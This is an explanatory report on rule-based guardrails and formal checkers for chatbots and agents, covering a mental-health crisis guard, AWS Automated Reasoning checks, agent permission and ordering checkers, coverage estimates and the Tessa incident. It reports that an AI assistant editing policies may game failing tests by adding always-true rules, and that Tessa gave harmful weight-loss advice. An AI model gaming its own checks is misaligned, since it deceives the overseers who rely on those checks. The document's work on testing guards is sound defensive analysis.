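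The program that tested every combination confirmed that each check can fire and that each combination gets exactly one verdict. It could not have found a gap, because the guard passes a reply by default when no check fires. The design is therefore cautious about unknown facts but not about anything its four checks do not cover.

### The same model as extractor and as judge

Lyu and colleagues compared the guard with a language-model judge to see what the rules and facts add. The judge is a learned guard that reads the conversation and the rules and gives its verdict directly. The judge and the extractor both used Llama-3.3-70B with the same settings. Both methods used the same policy, but only the guard had the exact text match for 988 and 911.

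They ran both the guard and the judge on 294 conversations from *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), which took users' messages from public mental-health data sets and recorded replies from five chatbots. The guard and the judge reached the same outcome in 104 conversations (35%). The judge gave identical answers in three repeated runs, so chance does not explain the disagreement.

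The judge often failed to apply the rule to crisis numbers that the model could evidently detect. Of the 294 replies, 65 contained 988 or 911, and the judge ruled that 55 of those lacked a crisis resource. When Lyu and colleagues used the same model as an extractor to check whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54. When the judge explained its reasoning before ruling, it still made the error on 54 replies.

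The guard cannot make this error, because the text match decides the answer. That advantage comes from one line of code, and a developer could give a judge the same information. The error also accounts for little of the overall disagreement. When Lyu and colleagues corrected it by hand and ran the judge's answers on the four checks through the guard's final step, agreement was only 41.5%.

The judge raised fewer false crisis alarms than the guard. Clinicians had labelled 94 of the messages and found that 81 of the replies did not violate the crisis check. The guard raised the alarm on 39 of these (48%) and the judge on 23 (28%). Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations, but 13 is too few to show a difference. In a sample of 50 plainly harmless conversations, the guard blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked 4.

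The comparison on the non-reinforcement check favours the guard. The judge reported 106 violations, and the first author reviewed a random sample of 20, consulting a clinician on unclear cases. Nineteen contained neither a numeric target nor any affirmation of the behaviour. The other was a real violation that the guard had missed because the extractor failed to detect a numeric target. When the researchers let the judge give an explanation, it reported only 35 violations, so some of its poor performance came from how they had prompted it.

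Neither method is clearly safer on this evidence. The guard's advantage is that it lists the facts behind each verdict, so a developer can find which fact was wrong for the missed target. Nobody has yet tested whether the list helps an independent auditor find errors. The guard is also slower, taking about 14 seconds per conversation compared with the judge's 4.

### When new wording changed the facts

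The most useful result for anyone who maintains a guard came from a revision. The clinicians added self-injury as a trigger for the crisis check, narrowed the definition of acute distress, and decided that impairment counts only if it is linked to the user's symptoms or state of mind. The team wrote these decisions into the rules and reworded the extractor's questions to match.

After the revision, the extractor correctly found no crisis signal in 61% of the messages for which the clinicians had labelled the crisis check irrelevant, up from 28%. But the share of relevant messages in which it found a signal fell from 94% to 83%.

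Lyu and colleagues then tested both versions on 500 held-out prompts from a benchmark of borderline health questions built to expose systems that refuse too much. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the replies. The number of replies that the guard blocked rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%).

The new rule seemed the most likely cause. Lyu and colleagues had stored the facts from both versions, so they could apply either set of rules to either set of facts without running the model again.

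| | Old rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts from the old questions** | 30 blocked | 1 of the 500 outcomes changes |
| **Facts from the reworded questions** | 74 blocked | 80 blocked |

With the reworded questions, even the old rules blocked 74 replies. The rewording accounts for 44 of the 50 added blocks, and the rule changes account for the other 6.

Most of the extra blocking came from the question about acute distress. Under the narrower definition, the extractor left the answer undetermined for some prompts where it had previously answered "no". In 56 of the 500 conversations it also broke the required format, and a repair program corrected the punctuation without changing the answer. The guard treats an undetermined crisis signal as present, so it blocked all 56. It blocked 5.4% of the other 444 conversations, slightly less than before the revision.

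The effect of a rule can therefore depend on the wording of a question elsewhere in the system. The self-injury trigger changed only 5 of the 294 outcomes on the earlier facts, but 42 on the facts from the reworded questions. A team that reruns its solver after editing a rule should also rerun its test conversations after editing a question, and it needs to keep the old facts to separate the effects of the two edits.

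### What failing closed cost

The guard fails closed on every unknown fact. It treats an unknown crisis signal as present, unknown distress as high, an unknown context as self-harm and an unknown referral as missing. Of the 500 replies, the guard passed 56 unchanged, added a referral line to 364 and blocked 80. It added the line to 359 of the 364 because the grade of distress or impairment was unknown.

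Lyu and colleagues used the same stored facts to recalculate the outcomes under two other policies. If unknown facts never triggered a check, the guard would pass 471 replies unchanged, add a referral line to 5 and block 24. If a person reviewed every conversation with an unknown fact, they would have to read 431 of the 500.

These figures show the drawbacks of failing closed on this sample, but Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that it catches a crisis that the other policies would miss. They showed the clinicians these drawbacks, and both clinicians chose to keep the policy. That choice is defensible for a chatbot that people may use in a crisis, although users may learn to skip a referral line that appears on nearly three-quarters of replies.

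The effect of unknown facts also depends heavily on what people ask. In the main sample of 294 conversations, ignoring unknown facts would have changed only 2 outcomes, while human review would have been needed for 42 conversations. The borderline health prompts produced far more unknowns.

Some of those unknowns may arise because the extractor's questions do not specify what to record when a message gives no sign of distress. "None" and "undetermined" are both reasonable answers, but they lead to opposite results under this policy because the guard treats "undetermined" as high distress. Nobody has tested how many of the 359 referral lines would disappear if the instruction were clearer. The running example has a milder version of this problem. Its staff have to decide whether to record "no" when a user mentions no warning symptom, and its fact for symptoms has no "unknown" value.

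### Facts without a settled answer

Lyu and colleagues do not know how accurate their extractor is, because the clinicians marked which checks mattered for each message but not whether each fact was true. For the nine facts about the reply, the only reference is the text match. The existing labels suggest that the extractor reports a context of self-harm or disordered eating too often, but measuring this properly would require clinicians to label the individual facts.

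Better labels would still leave some facts in dispute. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had four experts sort 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or "no crisis". Pairs of experts agreed on 58% to 72% of the messages. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. In the guard study, the two clinicians chose the same severity for 59 of 94 messages and were within one level of each other on 89. For 52 of the 94, the reference label is the more experienced clinician's, so an extractor that disagrees with it may not be wrong.

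Lyu and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. It used one extractor, two clinicians from the research team, and conversations of a single message and reply. If a risk becomes visible only over several messages, the extractor may record a definite "no" from the latest one, and failing closed does not help because it applies only to unknown facts. The list of crisis numbers is American, and nobody has evaluated the referral line or the replacement messages, which are placeholders. A reply can pass the four checks and still be clinically inappropriate. Lyu and colleagues say that the guard is not ready for users, because only 56 of the 500 borderline prompts got through unchanged.

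## Running a rule checker on current AI guardrails

The team behind the mental-health guard wrote its rules, its extractor's questions and its solver's properties by hand. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, automate much of this work. They turn a company's written policy into logical rules and use an SMT solver to test whether a chatbot's answer follows from those rules. An airline could use them to compare its chatbot's answers about refunds with its refund policy.

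According to *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the service returns findings but does not block anything. The customer's own program must then send, rewrite or withhold the answer. A company that uses the service still has to write a small rule guard that uses those findings as its facts.

### From a document to rules

The customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, such as a staff handbook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how a program then splits the document into passages and a language model looks in each one for statements it can express in logic. The model writes them as rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers, and declares the variables they need, which correspond to the facts of a rule guard. If a rule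 is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The program then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines the rules. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, far more than most reviewers will read closely.

The customer also gets a fidelity report. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes, it includes an accuracy score for how closely the rules match the document and a coverage score for how much of the document they represent. Each rule links to the sentences it is based on, a feature AWS announced in February in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). A pharmacist can use the links to check a rule without reading any logic.

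The coverage score measures how much of the written policy the rules reproduce, not how many of the possible cases they handle. If the medicine company's policy never mentions patients of unknown age, rules that reproduce every sentence of it can get full marks and still not cover those patients.

### What the quality report looks for

The service also checks the rules themselves. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport*, the resulting report contains:

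- rules that may conflict
- variables, types and values that no rule uses
- disjoint rule sets, which are groups of rules with no variables in common
- the number of rules, variables and types.

AWS calls this an analysis of "quality and completeness", but the report has no entry for missing rules or uncovered cases. An and colleagues don't list a search for such gaps among their program's checks either. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), a paper on European train control data, notes as a remaining risk that a checker cannot catch a language model's error if nobody has formalised a rule against that kind of error.

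The list of unused values is the closest thing to a search for gaps. It would flag "unknown" in the running example, as the search for missing values in older checkers would. AWS presents unused values as candidates for cleanup. Deleting "unknown" would clear the warning but make the guard worse, because the language model would then have to classify every patient as "adult" or "child". AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends adding a value such as OTHER for inputs that fit nowhere else, but that value will also count as unused until somebody writes a rule that mentions it.

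Unused variables can cause errors when a language model translates an answer into logic. If the rules test "tenureMonths" and an unused "monthsOfService" is still on the list of variables, the model may fill in the wrong one.

Disjoint rule sets often mean that a document covers two unrelated subjects, and AWS suggests a separate policy for each. They could also come from a broken chain, in which one rule concludes "routine" and the next tests "standard reply", although both terms came from the same idea in the document. This warning would probably not appear in a guard, because the rules that give verdicts all share the verdict variable, which keeps them connected even when a chain between two of them has broken.

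Customers can search for missing rules themselves. AWS lets them export the rules, which are already in SMT-LIB, so they can use a solver such as Z3 to look for gaps in the rules' conditions.

The service's generated tests may also reveal a gap. A solver produces scenarios that the rules allow, and a reviewer decides whether each one should be possible. No language model translates these scenarios, so if one looks wrong, the fault must be in the rules. A scenario in which the guard passes a dose for an unknown patient would expose the gap in the running example, if the solver generates it and the reviewer notices the error. An and colleagues do not measure how many gaps people find this way.

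Failing tests can also lead to bad repairs. AWS's *자동 추론 정책과 함께 Kiro CLI 사용*, the Korean edition of a guide to editing these policies with an AI assistant, warns that the assistant may get a failing test to pass by adding a rule that makes one answer true in every case, which ruins the policy. The guide also tells the assistant that if a test returns "satisfiable" where its writer expected "valid", the expectation is probably wrong and the assistant should change it. This is risky because a missing rule produces the same mismatch, so changing the expectation could hide a gap.

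### From an answer to a result

When a chatbot answers a question, the service separates the exchange into premises and claims. In one of AWS's examples, an employee asks about parental leave and says that they work full-time and have been with the company for 18 months. Those two details become premises, and the chatbot's "yes, you are eligible" becomes the claim. Several language models (three in the published tests) translate the exchange independently, and a solver checks whether their translations mean the same thing. By default, all the translations must agree. The solver then tests the claim against the rules.

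There are seven possible results. In the examples below, the staff have entered R1 to R5 with the verdict as a variable, and the service is checking the claim "the verdict is pass".

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and the rules | Within limit, adult, no symptom |
| Invalid | The premises and the rules contradict the claim | Above limit, adult, no symptom, where R1 requires "block" |
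| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Within limit, unknown patient, no symptom, where no rule fires |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | Above limit, child, no symptom, where R1 and R5 conflict |
| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about what the text means | One model reads "two of the strong ones" as above the limit and another does not |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | A reply about delivery times |
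| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits | A reply with hundreds of connected claims |

An "impossible" result can therefore indicate a conflict in the rules, "satisfiable" can indicate an answer that the rules leave undecided, and "no translations" can indicate text that the rules do not cover. Each result can also have other causes. For example, if a reply concerns a mother and her son, and the models record them as one patient who is both an adult and a child, the result is "impossible" even if the rules are perfect.

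"Satisfiable" often means that the exchange left out a fact the rules depend on. An and colleagues give the example of a senior citizen who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot says this is not enough. Without credits, which the park sells at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, the senior price is $35.75 with tax. Using credits cuts the senior discount from 40% to 25%, but a visitor who buys $15 of credits for $9 pays only $35.34 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged the chatbot's answer correct. The service returned "satisfiable" with two scenarios, one with credits and one without.

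These two scenarios can help the staff recognise a missing rule. If they differ in some fact, such as the use of credits, the chatbot may only need to ask about it. If they differ only in the verdict, the rules do not determine which verdict is correct.

A result of "valid" covers only the text that the models could translate. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service might return "valid". This is an unlisted situation. Unlike a table of cases, the service can list phrases that seemed relevant but matched no variable, and AWS expects "fake doctor's note" to be among them. If a draft recommended a tablet together with the hot lemon drink, the drink might also appear on this list.

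A developer can easily overlook the warning, because the service summarises its findings by reporting the worst one, and AWS's five-entry ranking from worst to best omits "no translations". The list also depends on somebody mentioning the situation. If the man with the headache never says he took a cold remedy, there is no phrase to flag.

### What one conflict does to other answers

The precedence policies from the running example don't work here, because formal logic applies all the rules at once. R1 requires "block" for any excessive dose, and R5 requires "refer" for any dose given to a child. The verdict cannot be both, so the solver derives that no reply ever states an excessive dose for a child. When such a reply arrives, its premises contradict the rules and the result is "impossible". The same happens in all five conflicting cases.

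A conflict can also lead the solver to prove a false claim. Suppose the solver is given only the fact that a reply states a dose above the limit. R1 then makes the verdict "block". R5 would make it "refer" if the patient were a child, and R2 would make it "escalate" if there were a warning symptom. The solver would therefore confirm as valid the claim that the patient is not a child and has no warning symptom, even though nothing in the reply supports it.

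An and colleagues found a conflict in rules extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with the general statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The language model that extracted the rules had turned the general statement into a rule without its exceptions, so the rules needed correcting. When the chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that they could have a refund, the service returned "impossible" and the two conflicting rules.

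This explains why rewording an answer doesn't help with a conflict. In one experiment, a language model revised rejected answers for up to five rounds, using the service's feedback. It made 83% of the "invalid" answers and 69% of the "satisfiable" answers valid, but none of the "impossible" ones.

AWS's guide to the AI assistant warns that conflicting rules make the policy return "impossible" for every request, while its page on best practices limits the problem to inputs that involve the conflicting rules. The effect depends on the conflict. The conflict between R1 and R5 leaves most cases unaffected. But if one rule sets the verdict to "pass" with no conditions and another sets it to "refer", no combination of values satisfies both. A solver can prove any claim and its opposite from such a contradiction. Because the service checks for contradictory premises before it checks for valid claims,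 it returns "impossible" for every request instead of confirming every claim.

A single rule without conditions can do nearly as much damage. An ordinary guard tries its catch-all rule last, but in this service no rule comes last. If the staff enter the catch-all simply as "refer", it applies to all 18 cases and contradicts other rules in 16 of them. The two exceptions are the case that no other rule covers and the case where the only other rule that applies is R5, which also refers the reply.

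To give one rule precedence over another, the staff have to add an exception to the conditions of the lower-priority rule. The pharmacist's decisions put R2 first, then R5, then R1. R5 therefore needs the extra condition "no warning symptom", and R1 needs both "no warning symptom" and "not a child". These changes remove all five conflicts but do not close the gap.

### How many correct answers it confirms

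In the preprint behind the service, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported a "soundness" of over 99%. An and colleagues, a group that includes most of the same people, explain how they tested it. They started from 391 questions about 59 documents, with answers that hold only under certain conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed a condition, reversed the claim or merged contradictory conditions. This gave 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not confirm. They ran the service on each answer three times, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand.

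| | Confirmed as valid | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| All other answers | 10 | 548 |

Soundness here means the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrongful confirmations. Ten were, so the score is 99.4%. The service confirmed only 14.9% of the correct answers.

The soundness score is easy to misread because it rewards withholding confirmation. A service that never confirmed anything would score 100%, and one that confirmed everything would still score 67%. An and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend the measure because companies want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrongful approval. That is sensible to measure, but it differs from the chance that a confirmed answer is right. Of the 179 answers the service confirmed, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. AWS blurred the difference in its February announcement by advertising "up to 99% accuracy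 at detecting correct responses". By the usual definition of accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, the service scored 42.4% in this test.

The service is cautious partly because it requires three translations to agree. With a single translation, it confirmed 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. With three, it confirmed 17 fewer wrong answers but also 148 fewer correct ones.

Correcting the rules helped with both problems. With the uncorrected Ryanair rules, the service confirmed 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the 18 other answers. After several hours of work on the rules, it confirmed 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. The test was small, and only about a third of its questions were new to the people who had edited the rules.

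The chatbot can revise an answer that the service does not confirm. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the service marked valid from 9% to 46%. The same service checked the revised answers, so this does not show how many were correct. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

Almost everyone on the team works for AWS. The team has not published its altered data set, so outsiders cannot repeat the main test. An and colleagues also caution that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes language models make.

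### Permissions for an agent's actions

Automated Reasoning checks judge statements. Amazon uses Cedar, a language for rules that permit or forbid an action, to control what software agents may do. *AutoCedar* (2026) cites a May 2026 AWS article about the choice of Cedar for Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for agents.

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. Every request therefore gets a decision, and a gap in the rules leads to a refusal. If the staff permit refunds on orders but forget subscriptions, the agent cannot refund a subscription, and a customer will probably complain. A permission broader than its writer intended is more dangerous, because customers are unlikely to report a refund they should not have received.

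A solver can help with this by comparing two versions of the rules and finding a request that only one of them allows. It cannot tell whether the staff wanted the difference. Judging that requires someone to understand what the rules permit, which people find hard. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that describes in readable form which requests a policy allows. It counts requests to check that the description is faithful, and uses an exact but less readable version if it is not. In their user study, reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of checking a policy change rose from 39% to 93%. However, the tool's developers measured this themselves, and they studied access to cloud systems rather than rules for AI agents.

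Vatsa and colleagues found that language models explained policies fluently but were not reliable enough at working out what the policies allowed, so the models could not replace the tool.

### Rules about the order of actions

Some faults appear only in a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to disconnect a computer from the network, for instance, but only after confirming that it is the right computer. *CaMeLoT* (2026) presents a tool that checks such rules before the agent does anything. The agent's language model writes its plan as a short program. The tool works out every path the program could take, and a model checker searches them all for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the language model gets that path and revises the plan.

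The developers tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as "resolve or escalate every ticket you create". They wrote one unsafe plan to break each rule, and the tool caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL, the system it extends, caught one. This shows that the tool can express rules that CaMeL cannot, as the developers intended. It gives little evidence of how often agents make these mistakes.

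A model checker also cannot detect that a rule itself is wrong. One of the seven rules requires every plan to disconnect the computer at some point, although the agent's job includes closing false alarms. The checker would reject a correct plan for a false alarm because the plan would break this rule.

The tool misses other faults because it lacks the information or the rule to catch them. When the developers translated 28 of CaMeL's security policies, 6 depended on information that is available only when the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file, so the tool leaves those to CaMeL. It also selects only rules that refer to something in the plan or its setting, so it doesn't check actions that no rule covers. In a benchmark of 97 tasks, 22 plans passed both systems but failed to do what the user had asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, and a stronger model would probably fail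 less often, but neither system had a rule against these failures.

If two ordering rules contradict each other, no plan can satisfy both. The language model would keep revising a sound plan until it ran out of attempts, much as the Bedrock service keeps returning "impossible".

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents using AGENT-C, which enforces ordering rules while the model chooses its actions, followed the rules 100% of the time and did no harm in the benchmarks. Full conformance is valuable if the rules are right, but it cannot show that a rule is missing. These figures, like CaMeLoT's, come from the tool's developers. As of October 2026, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) described it as unclear whether such monitoring has a measurable advantage on the attacks recorded in existing benchmarks, outside scenarios built to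 suit it.

### Checking the facts instead of the rules

A wrong fact can cause any of these tools to give a wrong result. In *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues use answer set programming to catch some wrong facts before anything acts on them. With this method, a developer writes rules and forbidden combinations, and a solver looks for a consistent set of conclusions.

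Their example is an online shop where a user asks for "blue cashmere coats under €1500 for a business meeting". A language model turns the request into facts, such as the colour blue and a maximum price. The solver rejects a fact about a column that the shop's table does not have. It also requires the words for each chosen category to appear in the request. If the model chooses suits because the request mentions a business meeting, the solver rejects that choice. The shop has a category for suits, but the user never wrote the word.

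This catches an invented fact that a format check would accept. But a rule that only looks for words has the weaknesses of a text pattern. If a user wrote "anything but blue", the rule would accept a filter for blue coats because the message contains "blue". In a medicine guard, if a parent wrote "my daughter", the rule would reject the correct fact "child" because that word isn't in the message.

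Alviano and colleagues demonstrate their design on a product table, where a wrong filter wastes a few seconds. Their assistant must leave irreversible steps, such as deleting records, to the user. A medicine chatbot has no separate final step to leave to the user, because a parent may act on the dose as soon as it appears.

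## Measuring how often a model reaches an uncovered case

A rule checker can find the one case in the running example that has no verdict, but it cannot measure how many users will end up there. Case coverage is the share of possible cases for which some rule fires, and traffic coverage is the same share measured over the model's actual outputs. The rules cover 17 of the 18 cases, so case coverage is 94.4%. Traffic coverage could be higher or much lower, because users aren't spread evenly across the cases.

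Suppose the staff examine 2,000 of the chatbot's drafts and find that 540 fall in the uncovered case because users often leave out the patient's age. The gap makes up 5.6% of the table but 27% of the drafts. If the chatbot always asked who the medicine was for before it stated a dose, the table would have the same gap, but hardly any drafts would reach it.

### Taking a sample

The staff should collect the model's original drafts, because the messages users received leave out everything the guard blocked or replaced. They sample the drafts at random from, say, a full month, to include nights and weekends. They run the extractor and the rules on each draft with the default verdict switched off, and count the drafts for which no rule fires. The same run shows how often each of the five conflicting cases comes up, so the staff know which conflict is most urgent.

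For a share of 27% in 2,000 drafts, the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 2,000), or about 1 percentage point. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true share is probably between 25% and 29%. Halving the margin would take four times as many drafts.

This calculation assumes that the drafts are independent, which they are not if many come from the same conversation. A user who leaves out the patient's age in the first message may never mention it. If the 2,000 drafts came from 400 conversations, the worst case would be that all five drafts in each conversation had the same result. The sample would then contain only as much information as 400 independent drafts, and the margin would be more than 4 points. The staff should therefore calculate the margin from the number of conversations.

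Extraction errors can hide a gap. If the extractor records "adult" for one in ten of the drafts that belong in the uncovered case, R3 passes them, and the count is 540 when the true number is 600, or 30% of the traffic. To correct for this, someone has to read a random subset of the sample and fill in the facts by hand.

### Situations missing from the sample

Suppose the staff also search the 2,000 sampled drafts for any that recommend two products with the same active ingredient, and find none. The chatbot may still write such drafts. If it does so at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in the sample is (1 − p)<sup>2,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so 0.15% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

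A chatbot that writes 10,000 replies a day could therefore recommend a double dose of the ingredient up to 15 times a day. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the staff would need to read about 30,000 drafts without finding one such recommendation. At a minute per draft, that would take 500 hours.

The 0.15% applies to one event that the staff knew to look for. They can also estimate how often a kind of situation that nobody has seen yet will come up in the chatbot's conversations. To do this, they read the drafts together with the users' messages and sort them into kinds of situation, such as "one adult, one product" or "doses for two people". If 36 kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next reply is of an unseen kind is 36 ÷ 2,000, or 1.8%.

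To see why, suppose one of the 2,000 drafts is set aside at random. The chance that its kind is missing from the other 1,999 is 36 in 2,000, because only 36 drafts are the sole example of their kind. The next draft from the same traffic has almost the same chance of being a kind missing from all 2,000. With only 36 such kinds, the estimate could easily be off by more than half a percentage point in either direction.

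The result also depends on how narrow the staff make their categories. If they treat questions about dogs, cats and rabbits as three categories, they will probably find more categories that appear only once than if they use a single category for pets. They should settle the categories before counting, and they shouldn't use the 18 cases as the categories. Every draft fits one of those cases, so the estimate would not measure how often unlisted situations arise. Even with good categories, 1.8% is not a rate of harm, because many new situations will need no new rule.

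### When an estimate goes out of date

Both estimates assume that the staff drew the sample at random from the traffic they want to know about, that the drafts are independent, and that future traffic will resemble past traffic. A new model, prompt or user group can break the last assumption. For example, a new model may state a dose where the old one asked a question. If the company launches a children's syrup, parents who were not in the sample will write in.

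Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, show that changing the model can greatly change how many outputs a guard lets through. They put the same five rule-based checks, which covered matters such as output format and missing required information, around different models that gave clinical advice. On 2,935 scenarios derived from patients' records at three hospital sites, the guard let through 98% of the outputs of Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 36% when they repeated the evaluation with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

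Small changes to a system also mattered. After Wu and colleagues trained the 8B model further on clinical examples, its rate of rule violations, measured without the guard, rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three benchmarks. The model could still reason clinically but could no longer produce the required format. With another model, Qwen 7B, a better prompt for repairing rejected outputs roughly doubled the share that the guard let through.

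Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, is an example of uncovered cases in public use. It originally chose among prewritten replies, so its rules did not guard a generative model. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. The most common problem was that users wrote things the scripts did not anticipate. In one exchange, Tessa asked what made the user feel good about themselves. The user listed things they hated about themselves, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

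Chan and colleagues replaced much of the automatic praise with neutral wording and fixed other faults. About half of the comments, 26,305 lines, came in on or after March 10, 2020, after many of these changes. They found only a few minor errors in those comments. They published no failure rate, and their reviewers judged for themselves what counted as a problem.

Their review covered the scripted version. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature in 2022 that could generate new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to tell her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. Maxwell published her concerns,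 and the National Eating Disorders Association, which had been promoting the chatbot, took it offline on May 30.

Cass and the association disagree about who approved the change. Cass's founder said it was part of the association's contract, but the association's chief executive said nobody had told them. According to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

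The new feature also may not have caused every bad answer. In October 2022 the association had passed on a complaint that Tessa was urging a user to replace "unhealthy" snacks with "healthy" ones. Cass said that this text was prewritten, but a leader of the original research team denied that the team had written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an AI component already judged the tone of users' comments. That component could also make extraction errors, and it once treated "No, sorry" as agreement.

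The incident shows that a review of one version of a chatbot may not apply to the next. Only a few conversations became public, so the incident does not provide a failure rate. Michigan Public mentions no rule guard between the generated answers and the users, so Tessa is not evidence of how well such a guard would have worked.

### When a perfect guard is possible

No sample, however large, can show that a guard never makes a mistake, but a proof sometimes can. In November 2026, Amer and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their main theorem is that, for a model that can produce every finite string of characters, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given string is forbidden.

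If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a particular string is forbidden. They can try every prompt, with every possible set of random choices by the model, until the model produces that string. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. They then give the prompt and the string to the guard, which determines whether the string is forbidden. An exact guard would therefore provide an algorithm for deciding the policy, so it can't exist if the policy is undecidable.

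If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. So a guard that blocks every forbidden string must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A policy that forbids all and only false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, and so is one that forbids exactly those programs that would ever perform a harmful action. A program may run for any length of time before it does anything harmful, and no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will. A monitor can still enforce the rule against harmful actions exactly if it sees every action as the program runs and can stop each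 one in time. This favours checking a refund when an agent tries to issue it over judging the agent's code in advance.

The theorem gives no error rate for a real chatbot, partly because real chatbots limit the length of their replies. A limit makes the number of possible replies finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, even if it is just a list of verdicts. Nobody could write that list, because with 100 characters to choose from, there are 10<sup>2,000</sup> possible replies of exactly 1,000 characters. A shorter method may exist for a particular policy, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

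The theorem also counts strings regardless of how often a model produces them. Amer and colleagues show that a guard can misjudge infinitely many strings and still make mistakes extremely rarely in practice. Suppose a finite set of replies makes up more than 99.9% of a chatbot's traffic. A guard could store the correct verdict for each one and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden reply, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time, although it would be wrong about infinitely many strings that the chatbot almost never produces. The same construction works for any error rate above zero.

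A guard with a low average error rate can still fail often against users who try to defeat it. If one user in 1,000 tries this and half of those users succeed, forbidden replies will reach at least one user in 2,000, however well the guard handles everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy based on meaning or effect specify the tolerated error rate, the assumed kind of use and the expected attackers.

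Their definition of a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings also leaves out a problem that matters for the medicine chatbot. "Take one tablet now" is suitable for most adults with a headache but not for the man who has already taken the cold remedy. No set of forbidden strings can separate the two cases, because the string is the same in both.

### Published measurements

Nobody seems to have published a general rate at which generative models reach cases their guards' rules do not cover. A single figure would be of limited use, because traffic coverage depends on the model, the prompt, the users and the rules. Few studies look at guards in specific fields. The August 2026 review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* lists only six studies in its group on guardrails, documentation and other support systems. The available studies measure related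 things, such as how often rules catch known risks or how often a guard stops an output.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that an agent's program checks before each action. One rule requires the user's confirmation before the agent transfers money to anyone outside the family. The paper tests the language on 750 risky instructions for an agent that writes and runs code, 30 in each of 25 categories.

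The researchers report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. According to their detailed results, the agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 tests, and the rules stopped 333 of these, or 79%. Of the 89 programs the rules missed, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules stopped 91%. When the researchers inspected the 333 stopped programs, they judged 58 harmless.

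Every instruction was risky, and the researchers wrote the rules from the descriptions of the risks in the test set, which someone writing rules for a real agent would not have. These rates therefore don't measure coverage in ordinary use.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules after seeing a tenth of the scenarios. The rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining scenarios. Some misses came from rules that protected the sensitive files named in the examples but not similar files elsewhere. A rule for a household robot did not prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on a stove. These rules were based on the right idea but did not list enough of the situations it applied to.

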